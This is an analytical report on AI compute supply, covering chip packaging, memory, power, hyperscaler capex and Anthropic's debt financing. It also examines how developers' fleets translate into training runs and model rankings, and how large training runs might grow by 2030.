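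Chip packaging was the limit on compute growth in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC has since expanded that capacity quickly. Epoch AI uses industry estimates of 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

Logic has been much less of a constraint. The four companies used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic production in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI companies can therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. But if AI chips needed twice as many wafers each year and production stayed the same, their share would go from 12% to 96% in three years. Production does grow, so reaching that share would take longer, but Epoch expects advanced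 logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin by designing its own chips, but TPUs need the same factories as Nvidia's chips. Competition for wafers may also increase, because Nvidia's Rubin chips will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Google's TPUv7 already uses. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older process.

But Google can pay much more for each wafer before a TPU becomes as expensive as a comparable Nvidia chip. Broadcom's TPU shipments also doubled in the third quarter, which suggests that TPUs aren't losing out to other chips in the competition for components. Anthropic also benefits somewhat, because it buys TPUs. Scarce logic and packaging therefore give Google a small advantage over OpenAI, which still depends mostly on Nvidia, but little or none over Anthropic.

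### Memory

Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025. Epoch AI reports that all three suppliers are effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. AI companies can't solve this by outbidding other industries, because nearly all high-bandwidth memory already goes into AI chips. More supply requires new production lines, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines, including the lithography machines.

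Demand for memory is rising because companies are making more chips and each chip holds more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

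Higher memory prices probably reduce Google's cost advantage a little. A TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to produce and Nvidia's B200 about $6,400. If memory makes up 63% of each, a 50% rise in memory prices adds about $1,600 to the TPU and $2,000 to the B200. If passed on in full, the increase would add 13% to the roughly $12,000 that Google pays for a TPUv7, but only about 5% to the roughly $37,000 price of a GB200. Nvidia could also absorb the increase because its margins are large. Google would still pay far less per chip than Nvidia's customers do.

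Getting memory at all matters more, and that depends on long-term orders and prepayments, which favour Nvidia, Google and other companies with a lot of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their memory inside chips from suppliers that can make those commitments. There is little sign so far that the shortage has favoured either side.

### Power and places to put chips

The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 need about 21 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, assuming the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet (945 H100e per megawatt). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's power draw to that of New York state. Power demand grows more slowly than compute because chips become about 40% more efficient each year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, power has to grow 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8-fold a year. Even at that slower rate, demand would grow tenfold in four years, to around 210 gigawatts.

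Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But the speed of the largest sites doesn't show that the average site gets its power on time. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, only 3% of its planned spending, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

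A data center site is only useful once it has a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a builder. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic's financing, stresses that such a site is not interchangeable with empty land. The shortage of ready sites therefore mostly causes delays. If compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, a company whose chips all start running six months late has 37% less compute running at any moment than it would have had on schedule.

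Delay is also expensive. In the deals Epoch AI describes, the chips for one gigawatt cost roughly $35 billion and the buildings about $11 billion. If the chips are useful for five years, each month they sit idle wastes almost $600 million. A company facing such a delay should be willing to pay much more for a site with power, which may help explain why Google rents GPUs from SpaceX at such high prices.

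Google has no obvious advantage in data center sites. In August 2024 it had the largest one, in Papillion, Nebraska, but SpaceX's Colossus 1 passed it within weeks, according to Epoch AI's data. Amazon's campus for Anthropic, Microsoft's site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have all held the record since. These records compare only individual sites, and Google may have more of them.

Anthropic has also shown that an AI developer can get power without owning data centres. It is getting 1.43 gigawatts through the cloud company Fluidstack, spread over five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts, most with different data centre developers. Filled with recent TPUs, the sites would hold about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Splitting the capacity across sites allows them to be built at the same time. It is less convenient for a single very large training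 run, but this matters less for inference and research.

### How much the hyperscalers spend

If companies spend enough on factories and power plants, the physical constraints loosen after a few years, so the supply of money is the most important long-term limit.

Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. In January, analysts' consensus for 2026 had been about $485 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, an article on a German investor site, adds Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius, which brings the total to about $970 billion, although Oracle's figure is for a fiscal year that ends in May 2027 and some of the money is not for AI. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate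 of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

This spending is catching up with the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to data for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew 23% a year, while capex grew 70%. The trends cross around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on the starting date of the cash-flow trend.

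The forecast held up well. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, from a Turkish finance site, puts capex for the four largest companies at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and their operating cash flow at $498 billion. A year earlier, cash flow had exceeded capex by $144 billion. Alphabet and Meta reached the crossing sooner than their own trends implied:

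| Company | Expected 2026 capex, $ billion | When capex passes cash flow on Epoch's trends | Position in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | Mid-2026 | Free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | Early 2027 | Negative free cash flow since the second quarter |
| Microsoft | 170 | Third quarter of 2028 | Free cash flow of $18.6 billion |
| Meta | 135–145 | Third quarter of 2027 | Capex above cash flow for the first time |
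| Oracle | 92.5 (year to May 2027) | Before mid-2026 | – |

The figure for Microsoft is from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, and those for Amazon and Meta are from the German article.

Past this point, a company has to fund further growth from savings, loans or new shares. It can still report a profit while its cash shrinks, because it pays for a data centre up front but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years of use. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion by June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The Decoder attributes $85 billion in new equity to Alphabet alone. Alphabet and Meta have also stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

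### How Anthropic borrowed for chips it could not afford

Developers without a hyperscaler's cash depend even more on lenders. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since identified almost $50 billion of debt financing the plan.

A company created for the deal borrows about $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the hardware if the payments stop. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the hardware that secures it.

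Broadcom, which profits from every TPU, covers most of the risk. If Anthropic defaults and selling the systems doesn't raise enough, Broadcom makes up the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion is unprotected and pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise accounts for at most the 2.75-percentage-point difference, since the protected lenders also accept a lower rate because they are repaid first.

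The other $15.2 billion pays for the five Fluidstack sites. Here too, separate companies borrow against future rent, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Investors still see risks, so the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75%.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders agreed to much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, and some accepted Anthropic's credit risk without a guarantee. The case for lending has since become stronger. Epoch estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

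It is less clear that the method can grow much larger. At the same debt per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts that Broadcom and its partners hope to finance by the end of 2028 would require borrowing roughly $690 billion. If Broadcom backed every deal as generously as the first, it would have to guarantee almost $600 billion, which it probably can't do. Its exposure falls as customers pay, and lenders may ask for less protection after a few years of payments, but they would then have to trust the developers themselves to pay.

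### Whether capex has to slow

*Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026), by the analyst firm Futuriom, warns that the large cloud companies could be heading for financial trouble. Revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025, while their capex grew by 60%. For 2026, the report expected revenue to grow by 15.5% and capex by 80%. Shareholders have also become nervous. Alphabet lost 12.3% of its value in one day after its third-quarter results, even though Cloud revenue had doubled.

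The four companies' capex and operating cash flow each ran at about $660 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026. If capex keeps growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, capex will exceed cash flow by roughly $310 billion in 2027 and $910 billion in 2028. The companies can probably fill the 2027 gap, which is only somewhat larger than what the five hyperscalers raised in the first half of 2026. The 2028 gap would be much harder to fill, and it would come on top of whatever OpenAI and Anthropic want to borrow.

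Professional forecasts for 2027 are similar. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion in capex and a cash deficit of about $163 billion, and a Goldman Sachs forecast of another $400 billion in debt.

The optimistic and pessimistic views mostly concern different years, and Epoch AI holds a version of each. In May 2026, it argued that once frontier developers have used up their existing room to grow, increasing compute 4-fold a year would require capex to more than double annually, even with better chips. If capex doubles each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it will reach $8 trillion in 2030, or several per cent of world output. Spending that much is plausible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

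The main disagreement is about revenue. If the developers' sales keep tripling, lenders will have good reason to fund capex in 2028 and perhaps 2029. If sales growth drops to 50% a year, as it eventually does at most companies, capex will have to slow soon afterwards. The 2026 figures support the optimistic case, but one exceptional year of demand for coding agents is weak evidence about 2029. Memory and powered sites look like tighter limits than money through 2027, and money looks like the most likely limit after that.

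Even if the world's annual spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, the total stock of compute would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, assuming chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. But OpenAI and Anthropic could then keep growing their compute 3- or 4-fold a year only by taking chips from other users even faster.

Of all these constraints, a shortage of money would help Google most. Google can pay for a large fleet out of advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic need lenders and investors to believe in years of further growth. Lenders already charge Anthropic's project 8.5% on debt that no larger company backs. A shortage would also hurt Google, which has guaranteed some of its customers' payments and has negative cash flow. Microsoft might fare better than Google because it still generates more cash than it spends. While money is plentiful, it helps Google's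 rivals more, because companies with fast-growing revenue can rent the kind of fleet that Google spent more than a decade building.

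## How a company's compute becomes a training run and a better model

It is hard to predict from a developer's total compute how good its models will be. Part of the compute serves users, most of the rest goes to experiments, and only what remains trains the models the developer releases.

### Inference and research

The balance between research and inference compute can shift quickly, as it did at OpenAI. In 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, so research and training took almost three-quarters. Epoch AI estimates that the split was roughly even in 2025, at about $8 billion each. Spending on research compute still grew, but inference spending more than quadrupled.

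Anthropic kept a larger share of its compute for research than OpenAI did. According to Epoch AI, it spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took 60%. If both companies split their chips as they split their spending, OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 720,000. OpenAI would then have had only about 1.2 times Anthropic's research compute, compared with 1.5 times its total compute. Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind had roughly 1 million H100e for research. If it did, all three were within about 40% of each other.

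### Experiments and final runs

Developers use research compute for much more than the run that produces a finished model. They also try out ideas at small scale, use existing models to write training examples for new ones, and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents they published when they went public in January 2026.

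| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Most of OpenAI's 9.6% went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which gives a total of roughly $390 million.

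That is a small part of a year's budget, but the run needed a lot of chips at once. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily in 2024, it had around 200,000 H100e at mid-year, when the run was probably under way. GPT-4.5 would have used about a third of them for four months.

The 9.6% is uncertain. OpenAI's spending figures come from press reports on documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They also list $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, so only part of the cost counts towards 2024. Epoch assumes two years, which doubles the amount to $2 billion. With four years it would be $4 billion, and the share of final runs would drop to about 7%. However, the final runs' share of computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often while researchers fix errors and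 wait between jobs.

MiniMax's higher share depends a lot on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's final runs, the share is about 12%, close to those of the other two.

So two developers with equal fleets can train models of very different sizes, and a large fleet helps mostly by letting researchers test more ideas. Estimates of the compute used to train any one model don't reflect this benefit.

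### How large a run a fleet can support

The size of a run follows from four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic for the model. Suppose a developer trains on 1 million H100e for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

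10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about 165 times the estimate for GPT-4 and 7 times the estimate for Grok 4, xAI's model from July 2025. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Training FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10^27 | 7 |
| 300,000 H100e instead of 1 million | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2 |
| 25% utilisation | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4 |
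| 10% utilisation | 0.9 × 10^27 | 1.7 |
| 200 days | 6.9 × 10^27 | 14 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation | 6.9 × 10^27 | 14 |

Utilisation of 40% is fairly optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for most of the training at MiniMax and Z.ai, whose chips have slower memory and connections than ordinary H100s. They assume 20% at most for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The chips spend most of that time generating attempts. This is inference, which is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. As developers do more reinforcement learning, they get fewer FLOP from the same fleet.

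Google's published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, give a rough measure of TPU performance. In the pre-training test, 8,192 TPUv7s reached the required quality in 1.70 minutes, and efficiency was still 96% at 4,096 chips. A group of 256 Nvidia GB300s took 31.96 minutes. If both groups trained the same model, the TPUs used about 13,900 chip-minutes and the GB300s about 8,200, so each GB300 did 1.7 times as much work per minute. That is closer to the UBS analyst's claim that a TPUv7 trains half as fast as a GB300 than to SemiAnalysis's view that TPUs get more out of their peak speed. But the comparison is unfair to the TPUs because there were 32 times as many of them, and larger groups lose more time to communication.

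The length of a run has a limit too, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much work per dollar. Together, that makes a dollar about 4.05 times as productive each year. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date and lasts L years. A longer run does more computing but has to start with older chips and methods, so what it achieves is proportional to:

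L ÷ 4.05^L

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch gives an interval of 6 to 14 months because the rates of progress are uncertain. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027. Developers can relax the limit by adding new chips partway through a run, but after that point larger runs will mostly need more chips rather than more time.

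### The largest known runs

In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Its developer, xAI, had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. xAI's Colossus 1 site had 200,000 H100e in early 2025, enough to perform Grok 4's training computation in about ten weeks at 40% utilisation.

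Other companies have probably trained larger models since. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest run reached 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size of the example above, around September 2026. Developers also had enough chips for a run of that size. In July 2026, Financial Express' *Inside Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Sundar Pichai had called the training of Gemini 4 Google's "most ambitious pre-training run yet". He gave no FLOP figure, so we can conclude only that the run was larger than Google's earlier ones.

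### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

Pre-training teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Post-training then makes the model better at particular tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In late 2024, researchers made post-training much more productive by training models to reason at length before they answer. A model could then reach the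 same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth as much. The tenfold cut in pre-training cost is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

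OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. But experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and good tasks for reinforcement learning take time to design. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

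OpenAI's final training run got smaller with GPT-5, but the experiments behind it grew, so GPT-5 doesn't show that the company needed less compute overall. Epoch used projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, close to the $8 billion now reported for 2025.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. Expanding post-training added little compute while it was only 1% of a run. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would match pre-training after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training would double the compute for the entire run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

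### One large site or many smaller ones

A single training run is easiest on chips that are close together, but Google has spread its compute over many sites. The next table compares each developer's largest site, using Epoch AI's data on large data centres, and applies the formula to a 100-day run on the whole site at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | Largest site at the end of 2025, H100e | Largest site at the end of May 2026, H100e | Possible run at the 2026 site, FLOP |
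|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 170,000 (Temple) | 760,000 (Prometheus) | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 470,000 (New Carlisle) | 690,000 (New Carlisle) | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 280,000 (Colossus 2) | 560,000 (Colossus 2) | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI | 370,000 (Fairwater Atlanta, shared with Microsoft) | 510,000 (Stargate Abilene) | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 210,000 (New Albany) | 310,000 (Pryor) | 1.1 × 10^27 |

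Google is last by this measure, but Epoch's data also include 12 other Google sites that were running in May 2026, each with between 47,000 and 220,000 H100e. All 13 sites together had about 1.6 million H100e. The data cover only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so Google presumably has many more.

A company can split one training run across several sites, but this is harder than using a single site. In the simplest method, every site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. At each step, every site calculates how each of the model's numbers should change. The sites then exchange these changes, average them and apply the average to every copy before starting the next step.

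For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, every site has to send about 2 terabytes per step. To do this in 10 seconds, it needs a connection of 1.6 terabits per second. Good fibre-optic lines can carry that, and distance adds little delay, since a signal covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds. Keeping the sites synchronized is harder, because if one slows down or fails, the others have to wait. Adding sites also means processing more data per step, and beyond some point this no longer speeds up learning much.

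The sites can instead train independently and average their copies of the model every hundred steps, say, which means sending a hundredth as much data. But the copies diverge between averages, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute.

Chips that work together on one copy of the model exchange data many times within each step, so they need to be at the same site. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of its chips generate attempts at tasks, and these chips only need to send back the results and receive an updated model from time to time.

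Epoch AI notes that training clusters spanning several campuses are uncommon, and that companies have demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Google may be better placed than most to train across campuses. Its Ohio sites in Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster are close together and had about 520,000 H100e in May 2026, slightly more than OpenAI's site in Abilene. Their proximity and capacity don't show that Google trains one model across them.

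The spread of Google's chips across many sites is probably only a modest handicap for DeepMind. Experiments and inference take up most of a developer's compute and fit on medium-sized sites. Google's largest site alone could support a run about twice the size of Grok 4's. Google is also building larger sites, including Goodnight, which Epoch expects to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027. Meta's Hyperion should be larger still, with 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. A site's total compute is only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the owner may divide the chips among several users or jobs.

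### Compute rankings and model rankings

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. Google's Gemini models set new records on it in March and November 2025. From December 2025 to September 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic set every new record. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Google owned far more compute than either company throughout this time. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described Google as having fallen behind both companies.

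Gemini 4 briefly brought Google back to the top. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index of nine evaluations, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls it a comeback after a year of irregular releases, and gives scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Google released a slightly better model, Gemini 4 Neon, but by then that was enough only for third place, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

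A lead of one or two points on such an index doesn't mean much. Carbon came first in four of the nine evaluations, but not in coding or office work. The two indices can also rank the same model very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 was second on the ECI in September, yet it scored ten points less than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, below even Meta's best model. Overall, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been close together at the end of 2026, after Google had been behind for most of a year.

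Models from other companies also suggest that more compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* calls Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, "underwhelming".

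FutureSearch also forecast which developer would lead at the end of 2026. It ranked Google first in both compute and data and Anthropic last in both, but still picked Anthropic because it gave more weight to staff and to the use of AI in research. That pick has held up reasonably well, since Anthropic was second on Artificial Analysis' index in October and still ahead of Google in November. FutureSearch's compute ranking has not held up as well, since it placed xAI second and OpenAI fourth, while Epoch's later estimates put OpenAI first and xAI fifth.

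### Why Google's fleet didn't keep it ahead

Much of the puzzle comes from counting all of Google's chips, when DeepMind had only about half of those running at the end of 2025. That was slightly fewer than OpenAI had, so there was little reason to expect DeepMind's models to be better than OpenAI's.

This doesn't explain why Google fell behind Anthropic, which had about three-quarters as much compute as DeepMind. The delay between buying chips and releasing models makes Google's lag harder to explain. Chips take weeks or months to install, a large training run takes several months, and post-training and testing add more time. OpenAI probably finished the main training of GPT-4.5 in September 2024 and released it in February 2025. A model released at the end of 2025 may therefore reflect the compute its developer had a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the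 end of 2024, twice as many as Anthropic.

The delay also means that Google's latest purchases have hardly begun to improve its models. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, too late to have contributed much to the Gemini 4 models released that autumn. Rivals' new chips face the same delay, so the delay helps Google's relative position only if Google's fleet has been growing faster than theirs, which it probably hasn't.

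More efficient methods could easily have made up for Anthropic's smaller fleet. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a developer with three-quarters of a rival's compute can match it with methods that are about three months ahead. With half the compute, it needs a lead of almost eight months. Leads of this size are plausible because a few researchers' ideas can change how a whole company trains its models. But nobody outside the companies can measure these leads directly, so "efficiency" is partly a label for whatever compute doesn't explain.

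There is better evidence that research choices matter. OpenAI used a great deal of compute to pre-train GPT-4.5, then got a better product from a smaller model with more post-training. Anthropic concentrated on coding, where demand grew fastest. Artificial Analysis notes that Google had historically done poorly with coding agents and that Carbon was a marked improvement. Financial Express reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had been delayed, and that Google designed Gemini 4 for coding and long tasks. DeepMind also works on many things besides chatbots and coding agents, so less of its research compute may go to the models these indices rank.

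Most likely, the split of Google's chips removed its advantage over OpenAI, and different research choices then put it behind Anthropic. The companies' order also changed several times within two years, sometimes within weeks, while their fleets changed much more gradually, so compute can't be the main reason for such fast changes.

### How much compute still matters

This doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because the comparison covers only companies that have a lot of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most compute of the five, 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which had the least. A year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to a slightly larger increase in compute than that. Among companies this similar, a good decision about what to train can outweigh a large difference in the number of chips.

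The gap to other developers is much wider. OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 was 23 times what Z.ai spent in a year and 35 times what MiniMax spent. The two Chinese companies' figures cover somewhat later periods, so the gap at any one time was even larger. Closing a gap of 23 to 35 times through better algorithms alone would take about three years at the current rate of progress, though followers can save much of that time by learning from the leaders.

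Some developers outside the five do well on particular tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 1678 on Artificial Analysis' evaluation of office work, compared with 1609 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon still had the highest score on the index as a whole.

Compute also matters because research depends on experiments. Researchers find efficient methods partly by testing many ideas, and they need large tests to learn which ideas still work in large models. A developer with more chips can run more of these tests at once. Some of what looks like better research at OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore come from compute they used earlier. DeepMind has had similar resources, so it has had the same opportunity. Gemini 4 suggests that DeepMind can still close a gap of several months when it gives a model priority.

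## How large and how costly training runs could be by 2030

The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the start of 2030, the largest run could be 60 to 1,400 times that size, depending on how fast runs grow. A middle case of 10^29 FLOP, or 200 times Grok 4, would occupy about as many chips as were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the hardware would probably cost a few hundred billion dollars.

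### Four limits on the size of a run

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the largest runs could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030, which would bring them to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Epoch estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow, assuming that it lasts two to nine months:

| Limit | What one run could get by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
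|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e, median 100 million | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, median 9 × 10^29 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible, with power the tightest limit and chips the next.

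Epoch expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 30 for AI and 60 for other uses. It guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of that, or about 8 gigawatts, into one run. It estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP from that of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training on 16,000 chips took 27 megawatts. The new run would be 5,000 times larger, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed 4-fold, 8-bit arithmetic would halve it, and training for 3 times as long would cut it to a third. The run would therefore need 27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 6 gigawatts.

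The data limit comes from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling. A developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model), and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters, this gives:

training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would therefore train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. The indexed web has only about 500 trillion tokens of text. Epoch thought images, video and audio could roughly triple the supply, and a developer can also train on the same data several times. Estimates of the usable supply span a very wide range because nobody knows how much a language model learns from video, or how many repetitions help. The range leaves out synthetic data, which is generated by models.

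Latency limits how much compute a training run of a given duration can use, however many chips it has. A model's layers run one after another, and each training step has to wait for the previous one to finish. Processing more data in each step helps only up to a point. This limit on compute is well above 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Epoch also checked whether one training run could span the United States. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, signal delay would add about 0.11 seconds to each step, which still leaves time for 240 million steps in 300 days. Transmitting the data in each update takes longer, but Epoch expected connections in 2030 to be fast enough for a run of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

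### Extending the trends

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* mostly extended existing trends and looked for reasons they might stop. Google DeepMind commissioned the work, but Epoch takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. Training compute had grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and on that trend Epoch expected runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion. Epoch's summary of the work, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives a more cautious figure of over $100 billion. The amortised cost, the share of the hardware's price used up during the run, would be in the billions.

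Costs and power demand have grown more slowly than training compute. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 2.5-fold a year, the power for the largest runs 2.1-fold, and the hardware cost of the largest clusters 1.9-fold. Developers got the rest of the growth in compute from better chips and longer runs. If these trends continue, the largest run would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030.

### What has happened since

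AI's power demand has grown faster than Epoch expected in 2024. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 21 gigawatts for computing equipment. If that grows 1.8-fold a year, it will reach 68 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Even if only half of that is in the United States, AI there would pass the 30 gigawatts Epoch forecast for 2030 about three years early. Epoch also expected the best-supplied company to have 10 gigawatts in 2030, but OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is already in the low double digits.

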